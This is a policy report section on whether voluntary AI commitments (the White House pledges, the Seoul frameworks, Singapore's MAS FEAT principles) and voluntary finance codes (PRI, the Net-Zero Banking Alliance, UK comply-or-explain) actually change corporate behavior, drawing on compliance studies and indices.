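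About 13% of the companies (roughly 386) name at least one AI framework they follow. Some name more than one, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Framework | Share of companies that name any framework | Approximate number | Share of all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 53% | 205 | 6.9% |
| NIST framework | 12% | 46 | 1.6% |
| ISO/IEC standards | 10% | 39 | 1.3% |
| Other | 43.6% | 168 | 5.7% |

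Few of the world's large companies publicly adhere to NIST's framework. Even if all 46 companies that name it were among the 600 North American companies in the sample, they would make up less than 8% of that group. There is no separate figure for Singapore's framework. A company that named it would presumably be counted under "Other", along with companies that cite their own internal principles.

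One page of the study gives 28.7%, rather than 13%, as the headline figure for companies that follow at least one framework. This is almost certainly a mistake. According to the text beside it, nearly nine in ten companies name no framework, which fits 13% but not 28.7%. The sector figures don't fit 28.7% either, because most are below 15% and the highest listed is 34.4%, for communication services. The same number appears nine pages later as the share of companies with AI impact assessments that also report a human-oversight policy, so someone probably copied it to the wrong place.

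The 13% counts public statements. Where a document was silent or ambiguous, the researchers recorded "insufficient information" rather than assuming the company lacked the practice. A utility could follow NIST's framework closely and never mention it because none of its customers ask. Silence about internal arrangements is even harder to interpret. About 40% of the companies report that a board or committee oversees AI, but only 12.4% report a policy requiring human oversight of AI systems, and only 2.7% report a formal register of their AI models. These differences are consistent with decoupling, but a company also has more reason to tell investors about a board committee than about its model register.

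### Whether the EU AI Act's lead shows the pull of law

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO take the EU AI Act's lead as a sign that companies are far more likely to follow a framework when the law compels them. This is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence for it. A company that sells AI in the EU has to obey the Act, so when it names the Act it acknowledges a legal duty rather than choosing among frameworks. Lawyers and investors also ask about laws, so companies have a reason to mention the Act even if they have done little to comply.

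Surprisingly few companies name the Act. Even if all 205 that do were European, they would make up only 30% of the 676 European companies in the sample, which counts Britain separately. This may be partly because many of the Act's duties did not yet apply in 2025.

Better evidence would compare what companies do inside and outside the Act's reach. Earlier data from the same initiative come a little closer to this by comparing regions. Companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa were generally ahead in publishing AI policies and setting up AI governance teams, while only 38% of companies in the Americas had published a policy. Thomson Reuters suggested the coming Act was the likely reason. That may well be right, but European companies also had years of practice with strict data protection law.

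### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken from the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers blame much of this disagreement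 on ambiguous wording in the commitments, so the companies may well have read them differently too.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple did worst, with 4 (13%). The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking AI-generated audio and images, or tracing their origin | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
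| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The 92% score for watermarking is misleading because eight of the companies make no models that produce audio or images. They had nothing to watermark, and the researchers gave them full marks. Without those 32 points, the average across all the commitments falls from 53% to 50%.

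Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Wang and colleagues give an average score of 17% for this commitment in their summary but 23% in their detailed results. The difference is due to Palantir, which, as far as the researchers know, does not develop frontier models (the most capable ones). The detailed results therefore give it all three points by default, and without those points the average is 17%. The record is poor either way. Of the other 15 companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points, Amazon and Google each earned one, and ten earned none.

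### One commitment, from wording to score

A company's score on the flaw-reporting commitment can depend a lot on the rubric. Companies promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes for responsibly reporting weaknesses in their AI systems, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs," which pay outsiders for finding flaws.

Wang and colleagues turned this sentence into two indicators. A company earned the first point if it had a program for its main AI model or system that was open to outsiders, with enough public information for them to take part. It earned the second if it had extended an existing bug bounty to AI.

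The commitment offered companies a choice of two measures, but the scoring gave one point for each. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned both points, and five companies earned one. Adobe was among the five because it extended its bounty to Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce earned nothing because it did not specify that its bounty covered its own AI systems. Together, the 16 companies earned 11 of 32 possible points, or 34%. If either measure is enough, as the word "or" in the commitment implies, eight companies kept the promise and the average rises to 50%.

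The researchers published the reason for every score, so anyone can redo this arithmetic. But the overall score of 53% depends partly on how they divided up the text. It is safer to use the study to compare companies or look up a particular promise than to conclude that the industry kept about half of its promises.

### What silence means, and the missing baseline

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they had done. A company could fulfill the other seven without publishing anything and score zero on them. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but earned no point for them because it published no evidence that they covered the kinds of risk named in the commitment. Anthropic was the only company that indicated it had a program to detect insider threats to its models. Others may have one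 and prefer not to discuss it, since a public description could help a thief. The researchers relied on companies' own disclosures partly for fairness, because each company could then control what evidence it put forward.

When a company promised to publish something, its failure to do so is evidence that it broke the promise. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that covered severe risks, such as help with making weapons. Some of the others may have a defense. The commitment exempted results that would be irresponsible to disclose, and the commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available, so a company with a modest model could argue that it was out of scope. Still, companies were plainly more willing to publish their models' capabilities, which helped them sell,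 than these safety evaluations.

Some companies have published accounts of how they met the commitments. Meta says it met the commitment to share information by releasing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers disagreed and counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. The commitment does not define sharing, so neither side is clearly wrong. Anthropic maintains a web page that lists what it has done to meet each of its promises, so critics can at least see which actions to check.

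None of this shows what the commitments changed, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The commitments may have achieved a lot if the average would have been 20% in early 2023, but very little if it would already have been 50%. The researchers' automated search also went back to the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so companies may have earned some points for earlier work. The EPA's 33/50 program had the same flaw because it counted emission cuts made before its launch.

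Comparing companies doesn't show whether the commitments changed their behavior. The seven that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Two of the 30 indicators reward companies for sharing information, and the members earned those points largely by belonging to the Forum. Without those two indicators, the gap narrows from 34 percentage points to about 30. The members' shared reputation might explain the remaining gap, but their size could easily explain it too, since they include the richest developers, with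 the most staff to write and publish safety documents.

### The Seoul promise had a deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a promise that was much easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, companies were to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and describe what they would do if they could not. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all."

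By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 companies had published such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories by then. One of the 12, Magic, was not an original signatory, so at most 11 of the original 16 had published a policy.

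A company could publish a framework and still not keep its whole promise. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), an AI watchdog group, announced that most of the 16 companies had not delivered all the components they had promised. It named Mistral, xAI and Meta among them, even though Meta had published a framework. A member of the group warned that companies could gain a good reputation from safety promises without keeping them, which is the skeptics' argument about signaling.

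The promise probably led to some frameworks that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Several companies had published policies before Seoul, starting in September 2023, so those were not a result of the summit. But others, including Meta and Microsoft, published their first frameworks in the week before the Paris summit. The deadline very likely affected at least when they published, and bringing a practice forward counts as additionality in the EPA's broad sense.

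Government attention does not seem to explain well why some companies published their safety frameworks. France had turned the Paris summit toward investment and economic opportunity. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, the summit almost entirely dropped discussion of risk, and participating organizations hastily arranged their own sessions on company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Companies that published anyway may have expected journalists and watchdog groups to track which companies did, or may have been finishing work they had started when governments were more interested.

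Developers have a worse record on promises without deadlines. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Because the agreement had no deadline, it is hard to say whether the three had broken it or were just slow to act. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements giving the equivalent American institute access to their models. They were the only two of the 16 White House signatories to earn the point for sharing information with government.

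Safety reports on individual models have had the same problem. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card for it until April. Google said the first release was experimental. Critics could reasonably object that people were using the model before they could read about its risks. However, the Seoul text required companies to be open about how they carry out their commitments but set no deadline for reporting on each new model.

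### Whether anyone could tell if a framework was broken

When a company publishes a framework, it makes new promises, and outsiders need to be able to check those too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria on how companies identify, analyze, treat and govern risks. The scores were low, which the researchers note may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power, from which some of their standards come. More seriously, they found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to determine afterward whether it had kept its word.

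An independent reviewer with access to the company could find out more. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares ways to do this. If reviewers grade the commitments as written, the result depends heavily on their interpretation. Alternatively, they could first turn each commitment into controls, as auditors do in finance. For example, a promise to restrict access to model weights could become a list of authorized employees, a log of every access and a monthly comparison of the two. A reviewer could then check whether the company did the comparison in a given month. This would make a vague promise checkable, but the company or a firm it hires would normally design the controls, and could choose ones that are easy to meet.

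### The retreat from pledges to pause

The most serious promise in these frameworks was to stop if a model became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic did so in February, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it will do as its models grow more capable.

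The companies mainly argue that if a careful developer stops and its rivals do not, less careful developers will still build the dangerous models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, but only if the leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that each can verify. The argument about competition is serious, but the companies could just as well have raised it when they made their original pledges. A pledge that applies only if every rival agrees also has little effect on what a company does in the meantime.

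It is unclear whether the retreat broke the Seoul commitments. The clause about not developing or deploying a model has no exception for competitors' actions. But the text allows companies' "approaches" to evolve, as long as they publish the changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic published its new policy, so it can argue that it followed the procedure. Critics can answer that a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds but must still stop when it fails to do so. The drafters could have prevented this dispute by listing which commitments companies could revise.

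A company that weakens its written commitments can still act cautiously. Two months after changing its policy, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and it did not offer the public a successor with safeguards until June. Holding back the product was costly. The old pledge may still have had some influence, but a company also has legal and commercial reasons to keep such a tool from criminals.

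### Where the companies stood in mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. For its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
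| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | Yes (as Zhipu) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

Signing at Seoul did not lead Z.ai or Mistral to publish a full framework. Z.ai had published none 16 months after the deadline it had accepted, and the reviewers told Mistral to publish a full one. On frameworks, Z.ai received the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral the same as DeepSeek, although neither Alibaba Cloud nor DeepSeek had signed anything at Seoul.

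Five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published fuller frameworks or updated existing ones. The Future of Life Institute connects this with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, and some state laws now require such frameworks. A new framework published from 2026 on is therefore poor evidence that a voluntary promise worked. The reviewers also found that the improved documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. For example, OpenAI's leadership could override its own Safety Advisory Group, and xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

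Mistral objected to the index, arguing in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the grading penalizes open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, because the businesses that use them can add their own safeguards. This is a fair complaint about indicators that assume the developer controls how people use its model. It does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework, since Meta also released open-weight models and published one.

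The grades call for some caution because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and Axios points out that several of the experts are known for their concern about advanced AI. Four companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) also did not answer the institute's survey, so the experts had less information about them. These problems could easily move a company from a D to a C, but they do not affect whether Z.ai has published a framework.

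### Canada's code and the Hiroshima reports

There is much less evidence about Canada's 2023 code. The government lists the signatories, but no one appears to have scored them measure by measure, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. Researchers could do this for at least some measures. For example, they could check whether developers of public systems have published information about what those systems can and cannot do, as the code calls for.

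Cohere, a developer based in Toronto, signed both the Canadian code and the White House commitments in September 2023. By the end of 2024 it had published the abilities and limitations of its main model, but no safety evaluations covering severe risks. Publishing the abilities and limitations is consistent with the Canadian code, but it is hard to credit the code for it, because Cohere had promised the White House the same thing in the same month and its customers would want the information anyway. Large developers have made so many overlapping promises that one document can count toward several of them, and no single government can show that its request led to the publication.

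The G7 countries' Hiroshima Process, named after their 2023 summit, has a code of conduct that lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. Companies signed the White House commitments, but for this code they can instead answer a common questionnaire, available since February 2025, about how they manage risks. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes the answers but does not verify them. Twenty organizations took part in the first round in April 2025.

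Published answers to a common set of questions are easier to compare than scattered blog posts and policies. They also let readers track a company over time, if it files more than once and its answers are specific enough to show changes. But companies write these accounts themselves, and a company with a poor record can choose not to file. Few companies outside the AI industry seem to refer to the process. In the data from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, it ranked below the ISO standards, so fewer than about 39 of the 2,972 companies named it as a framework they follow. Future of Life Institute counts participation among its indicators of openness, which gives developers a small reputational reason to take part.

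### Specific promises and vague ones

Developers did not keep specific promises more often than vague ones, at least as researchers scored them:

| Promise | Wording | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Specific, with a date | At most 11 of the first 16 signatories had done so a month after the deadline |
| Offer a bug bounty that covers AI (White House) | Specific, no date | 8 of 16 companies |
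| Publish safety evaluations (White House) | Fairly specific, no date | 5 of 16 |
| Run an insider threat program (White House) | Specific, but usually kept private | 1 of 16, not counting Palantir's automatic point |
| Protect children (White House) | Vague | 11 of 16 |
| Advance privacy (White House) | Vague | 10 of 16 |
| Stop if risks cannot be kept below thresholds (Seoul) | Specific, but each company sets its own thresholds | Four developers weakened their pledges to pause |

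Companies scored well on the vague promises because almost any constructive step could satisfy them. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organizations, even though they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They applied the same lenient standard to every company because the promise's wording provided no basis for a stricter one.

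How hard a promise is to keep also matters, perhaps more than its wording. A small team can write a framework in a few months, whereas a developer that pauses could lose its place in the market. Companies mostly delivered the frameworks and backed away from commitments to pause. A government that wants to know whether its requests change behavior should therefore be wary of counting those that are easy to meet.

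A precise promise with a date still has an advantage, because outsiders can quickly tell when a company has broken it. The Midas Project could publish its verdict within days of the Seoul deadline. A promise to advance privacy has no deadline, so nobody can say when a company has broken it. Most of Singapore's guidance has no date and asks for nothing public, so researchers cannot score it this way. The July 2026 chatbot information card is an exception, because the cards are public. Researchers could count them in July 2027, and would learn much more if they also recorded now what companies already tell their chatbots' users.

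## Evidence from voluntary codes in finance

Financial firms have followed voluntary codes for decades, and researchers can measure the results in loans, share portfolios and boardroom appointments. Bank supervisors can also see internal records that companies never publish. In Singapore, a supervisor has guided banks on AI since 2018, starting two months before the national framework came out.

### AI principles for Singapore's banks

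The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, also licenses and inspects banks, insurers and other financial firms. It introduced principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) as guidance for firms that use AI and data analytics, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018).

FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reprints the 14 principles. Some are fairly easy to check, such as those that an internal authority should approve the use of AI in decisions and that customers should have a way to appeal. Others need more judgment, such as the principle that AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage any group unless the firm can justify them. The imaginary lender whose model would wrongly refuse 18% of good borrowers in one group and 10% in another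 would therefore need a justification, but the principles don't define a good one. Gradient Institute's *Monetary Authority of Singapore* points out that they also don't indicate which fairness measure to use.

MAS started the Veritas project in 2019 to turn the principles into a method. Gradient Institute, an Australian research group, worked on the fairness part with HSBC, UOB and other members of a consortium of more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms. By January 2021 the consortium had applied the method to credit scoring and customer marketing, according to Rajah & Tann's *Guidance on Assessing Responsible AI Use in Banking and Insurance Sectors*. It later added methods for the other principles and released free software.

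Banks' fairness assessments now generally follow these steps:

1. The bank lists protected attributes, such as gender, race and age.
2. It checks whether a model uses any of them, or other data that closely track them, and identifies the groups at risk.
3. Where necessary, it measures how much worse the model's decisions are for those groups.
4. Where necessary, it justifies using the attribute, for instance by comparing the model's performance with and without it.

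The last step goes further than the AI Verify fairness test, which a lender can complete without defending the result. But the bank still decides what counts as an adequate justification, at least until its supervisor asks about it.

### What MAS found inside the banks

MAS has reviewed at least twice whether firms follow its principles. In June 2022 it published a review of whether certain firms' policies met the fairness principles and how well those policies worked when the firms used AI, according to DataGuidance's *MAS reviews implementation of fairness principles in use of AI*. Examining both policy and practice is the right way to detect decoupling, in which firms adopt policies but don't carry them out.

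The second review, in mid-2024, covered a wider range of AI risks at selected banks. MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) describes how common various practices were without giving numbers:

| How many of the banks | What they had in place |
|---|---|
| All | Extra data standards for AI, a section on explainability in their development standards, and monitoring after launch |
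| Most | A formal inventory of AI, a central statement of principles, and formal fairness assessments for uses that could significantly affect individuals |
| Some | Principles linked to specific controls and to the teams responsible for them |
| A few | Kill switches for the most critical AI applications |
| One | Independent validation of all its AI |

Most of the banks had written principles, but only some had linked them to controls. Most required independent validation only for higher-risk AI and used peer review for the rest, often by another team in the same reporting line. A peer reviewer may know the subject well but has less freedom to object than an independent validator.

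Banks were further behind on generative AI. Most were still updating their risk frameworks for it, and they mainly used it to help employees rather than to deal directly with customers. They also had trouble with AI from outside suppliers, who were sometimes reluctant to disclose their training data or algorithms. Some banks were exploring contracts that would let them audit suppliers or require suppliers to tell them when they added AI to an existing product.

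Even so, most of the banks MAS reviewed had an inventory of their AI models, whereas only 2.7% of the large companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study reported a formal register of theirs. Part of the difference is that MAS could ask about internal records.

It is hard to know how much of this the FEAT principles caused. MAS was collecting good practices to share, so it did not measure compliance or compare the banks' practices with those they had in 2018. The banks also built many of their AI controls on rules they already had for financial and statistical models. International banks faced similar AI principles in Hong Kong and the Netherlands. The principles probably had the most influence on fairness, where older model rules offered less help, but the review can't confirm this.

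### From principles to supervisory guidelines

MAS proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial firms in November 2025 and issued the final version on October 7, 2026. Boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks with clear accountability, and firms should manage those risks from development through use. Firms are also accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

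The MAS guidelines on AI risk management do not apply yet. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that firms should meet the first group of expectations from October 7, 2027 and the second by October 7, 2028. The first group covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over each AI system's life cycle and the firm's capabilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition. It plans to consult firms in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

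In the meantime, firms can use a toolkit that 24 banks, insurers and other companies helped MAS write, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026).

### Why a supervisor's guidance is harder to ignore

The guidelines are still soft law. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains that breaching MAS guidelines is not a crime and brings no civil penalty. But how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's assessment of the firm's risk, and MAS can require the firm to fix any shortcomings it finds. A supervisor that considers a bank risky can also inspect it more often or make it hold more capital.

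IMDA has no comparable power over a software company that ignores its framework for AI agents. It doesn't license the company to build AI or routinely inspect its records. A bank, however, has to deal with MAS for as long as it operates in Singapore. In terms of the earlier badge example, supervision makes detection more likely and the consequences of being caught more serious.

In March 2013, US federal regulators issued non-binding guidance on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, compared lenders under different degrees of supervision. The guidance reduced leveraged lending, mainly by large, closely supervised banks, but only after regulators clarified what they expected.

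However, much of the lending moved to firms that bank regulators did not supervise. Those firms also borrowed more from banks, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks. The guidance changed the banks' behavior, but whether it made the financial system safer is much less clear. MAS's guidelines cover all financial firms, so they would still apply if a risky use of AI moved from a bank to an insurer, but not if it moved to a company outside finance.

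Supervision can also change behavior without new guidance. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each American supervisory district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks that are not among the largest in their own districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and were less volatile, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is fairly strong evidence because a bank's rank depends partly on which other banks happen to be in its district.

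### Comply or explain

Britain's corporate governance code relies on shareholders rather than a supervisor to enforce it. Companies may depart from the code's recommendations, but stock exchange rules require listed companies to disclose whether they comply and to explain any departures. This lets a company keep an unusual structure if it gives shareholders a reason they can assess.

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined this system by following 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. It recorded which provisions each company followed and classified the company's explanations for the rest. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations that contained little information. If a company writes only that its board considers the present arrangements appropriate, shareholders can't tell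 whether they are.

The code applied to all the companies, so the study had no control group, and the rise in compliance could partly reflect a general change in business opinion. The poor explanations are a more direct finding, and they suggest that a duty to explain does not produce useful explanations unless someone reads them and objects to the bad ones.

In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code outperformed the others, including those that complied fully. These companies may simply have been better run, but a researcher who measured only compliance would have rated them lower than the full compliers.

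An earlier version of the code does seem to have changed how boards behaved. In 1992 the Cadbury Committee recommended that British companies have at least three outside directors and that different people serve as chairman and chief executive. Dahya, McConnell and Travlos (2002), in *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover*, studied several hundred listed companies before and after the code. Chief executives became more likely to lose their jobs, especially when their companies performed badly. The link between performance and dismissal strengthened mainly at companies that had adopted the recommendations.

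That last detail makes a recession or a change in public mood a less likely explanation, since either should have affected other companies too. But companies chose whether to adopt the recommendations, and some boards may have done so because they already planned to be tougher. Even so, this is better evidence than a count of compliant boards, because it shows what boards did rather than how they were organized.

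Another British target was simpler, and anyone could check it by counting the women on company boards. In 2011 a government-commissioned review led by Lord Davies recommended that women hold at least 25% of board seats at the 100 largest listed companies by 2015. Their share rose from 12.5% to 26.1%. The review had warned that the government might take more prescriptive measures if companies made too little progress, and the European Commission proposed a quota in 2012. The effect on management was smaller, as women still held fewer than one in ten executive directorships in 2015. Companies had met the target mostly by appointing outside directors, which disrupts existing managers less.

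### Comparing changes with a control group

To find out whether a code changed its members, researchers often use difference-in-differences, as Liang and colleagues did for model cards. Suppose some investment funds sign a code on responsible investing, and a rating agency scores the companies in each fund's portfolio from 0 to 100. These scores are invented:

| | Average score before | Average score after | Change |
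|---|---|---|---|
| Funds that signed | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Funds that did not sign | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Estimated effect of signing | | | +1 |

Signatories finished 11 points ahead of the other funds, but they were already 10 points ahead before anyone signed. Their scores rose by 6 points, while the scores of funds that did not sign rose by 5. Subtracting the second increase from the first leaves 1 point as the effect of the code.

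This estimate is right only if the signatories would also have improved by 5 points without the code. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, but the groups could still have diverged later for another reason. For example, if a fund hires a new manager who both signs the code and changes the portfolio, the estimate of the code's effect will include the effect of the manager's changes.

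MAS could use a version of this method. Its new guidelines cover every financial firm, so Singapore will have no control group, but MAS could compare the practices due in 2027 with those due in 2028. If firms improved the first set much faster between now and late 2027, the guidelines would be a likely cause. MAS would need to survey firms soon, before they start preparing, and ask the same questions again afterward.

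### Investors who promised to invest responsibly

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), launched with United Nations support in 2006, are a voluntary code for investors. Signatories promise to take environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues into account when they invest.

Kim and Yoon (2023), in *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG*, compared actively managed American mutual funds before and after they signed a voluntary code with funds that had not signed. Signatories attracted much more new money, but the ESG scores of their portfolios did not improve. Investors rewarded funds for signing even though the funds had not changed what they owned, much as in the earlier example without checks.

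Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022) compared the portfolios of institutional investors around the world in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*. Signatories outside the United States had better ESG scores than non-signatories, but American signatories' scores were at best similar to those of American non-signatories. Their scores were lower if they had recently performed poorly, served mainly retail clients or joined late, which suggests that some signed to attract customers. American signatories didn't improve the ESG scores of companies after investing in them.

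Every signatory had agreed to the same principles, so their wording can't explain the regional difference. Gibson Brandon and colleagues point to commercial motives, a less developed market for ESG investing in the United States, and American investors' uncertainty about whether their legal duties to clients allowed it. The better scores outside the United States do not show that signing improved anyone's portfolio, because European pension funds that already invested carefully may have been the most willing to sign.

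Both studies also depend on ESG scores, which are an unreliable measure. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared ratings from six agencies and found an average pairwise correlation of only 0.54. A fund could improve in ways that one agency would notice and another would miss. Still, poor measurement doesn't easily explain why new money arrived so quickly while the scores didn't change.

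### Banks that promised net zero

Lending is easier to measure than responsible investing. Banks that joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in April 2021 with United Nations support, pledged to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. They also had to set interim targets for the most polluting sectors.

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used official records of bank lending in 19 European countries to compare how lending changed at banks with and without climate commitments. The largest banks, and those that already lent most to polluting industries, were more likely to make a commitment. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program attracted similar members.

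Committed banks reduced lending to the sectors they had targeted, but banks without commitments changed their lending in much the same way, so the reduction was not evidence that the pledge had worked. Any effect was small, as the study was precise enough to rule out committed banks cutting credit to firms in the targeted sectors by more than 2.6% relative to other banks. Committed banks did not change their interest rates differently either.

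The researchers also tested an argument banks often make, that they can do more good by keeping a polluting client and persuading it to change. They found that firms were no more likely to set climate targets after their bank did. Persuasion may take longer than the study could observe, or may lead to changes other than a formal target. The banks' ESG ratings rose after they made their commitments, before there was any sign of a change in lending.

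Other studies have found larger effects. *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, by Kacperczyk and Peydró, examined large loans made jointly by groups of banks and found that high-emission firms later received less credit if they had borrowed from banks with climate commitments. These firms shrank somewhat, but the researchers found no sign that they became cleaner. Sastry and colleagues had much fuller lending records for Europe, so their result is more convincing for European banks, but it doesn't rule out an effect on large loans elsewhere.

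A narrower promise may work better. Green and Vallee, in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied banks' policies to stop or restrict financing for coal. Coal companies whose lenders had stronger policies borrowed less and were more likely to close coal-fired plants. These policies are voluntary, like industry codes, but each bank sets its own. They are easier to check than a promise about 2050 because an environmental group can identify a new coal loan and ask the bank to explain it.

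The six largest American banks left the alliance between December 2024 and January 2025, as Donald Trump prepared to return to the presidency and Republican politicians attacked climate alliances. In April 2025 the remaining members loosened the requirement to align their lending with limiting warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer, and in October the members voted to close the alliance, leaving its guidance available to banks.

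Member banks left when political pressure reversed, which fits the view that companies join partly in response to such pressure. Many of the banks said they would keep their own climate targets, so leaving did not necessarily mean lending more to polluters. Leaving might also have little effect on lending if the pledges had barely changed it in the first place.

### What carries over to AI

The codes that changed practice had few features in common, but in most cases an outsider with some power over the company could see whether it had complied. American regulators could inspect banks' leveraged loans. Shareholders in British companies could see who sat on the board and vote against directors. With the PRI and the net-zero alliance, by contrast, outsiders rewarded companies for joining, regardless of what they did afterward.

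Supervision carries over most easily from finance to AI, but only for deployers that already have a regulator. A bank in Singapore that uses AI to approve loans already has a supervisor with access to its records. Regulators of hospitals or airlines could also check how those organizations use AI without waiting for an AI law. Most companies that develop AI have no such supervisor. A developer can also serve Singapore from abroad, whereas a bank needs a local license to take deposits there.

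Comply or explain could also work for AI. Singapore's stock exchange, which already uses it for corporate governance, could require listed companies to state which parts of the national AI framework they follow and explain why they don't follow the rest. The British experience suggests that many companies would give uninformative explanations, so the exchange would need to reject those. The requirement would also not cover private developers or those listed elsewhere.

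Investor scrutiny is less promising. Investors could see who sat on a board but not whether a bank had pressed a client to cut emissions, and a company's AI testing is also hard for investors to see. Investors also care most about risks to their own money, so they have good reason to ask about a chatbot that could lead to expensive lawsuits, but less reason to ask about harm to people who will never sue.

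Finance also has much better data than AI does. European authorities record individual loans in a common format, so researchers could check banks' claims years later without the banks' cooperation. Nobody keeps a comparable record of AI systems, their error rates and the people they harm. Researchers could not do a study like Sastry and colleagues' on Singapore's AI framework today, even if they had a complete list of the companies that follow it.

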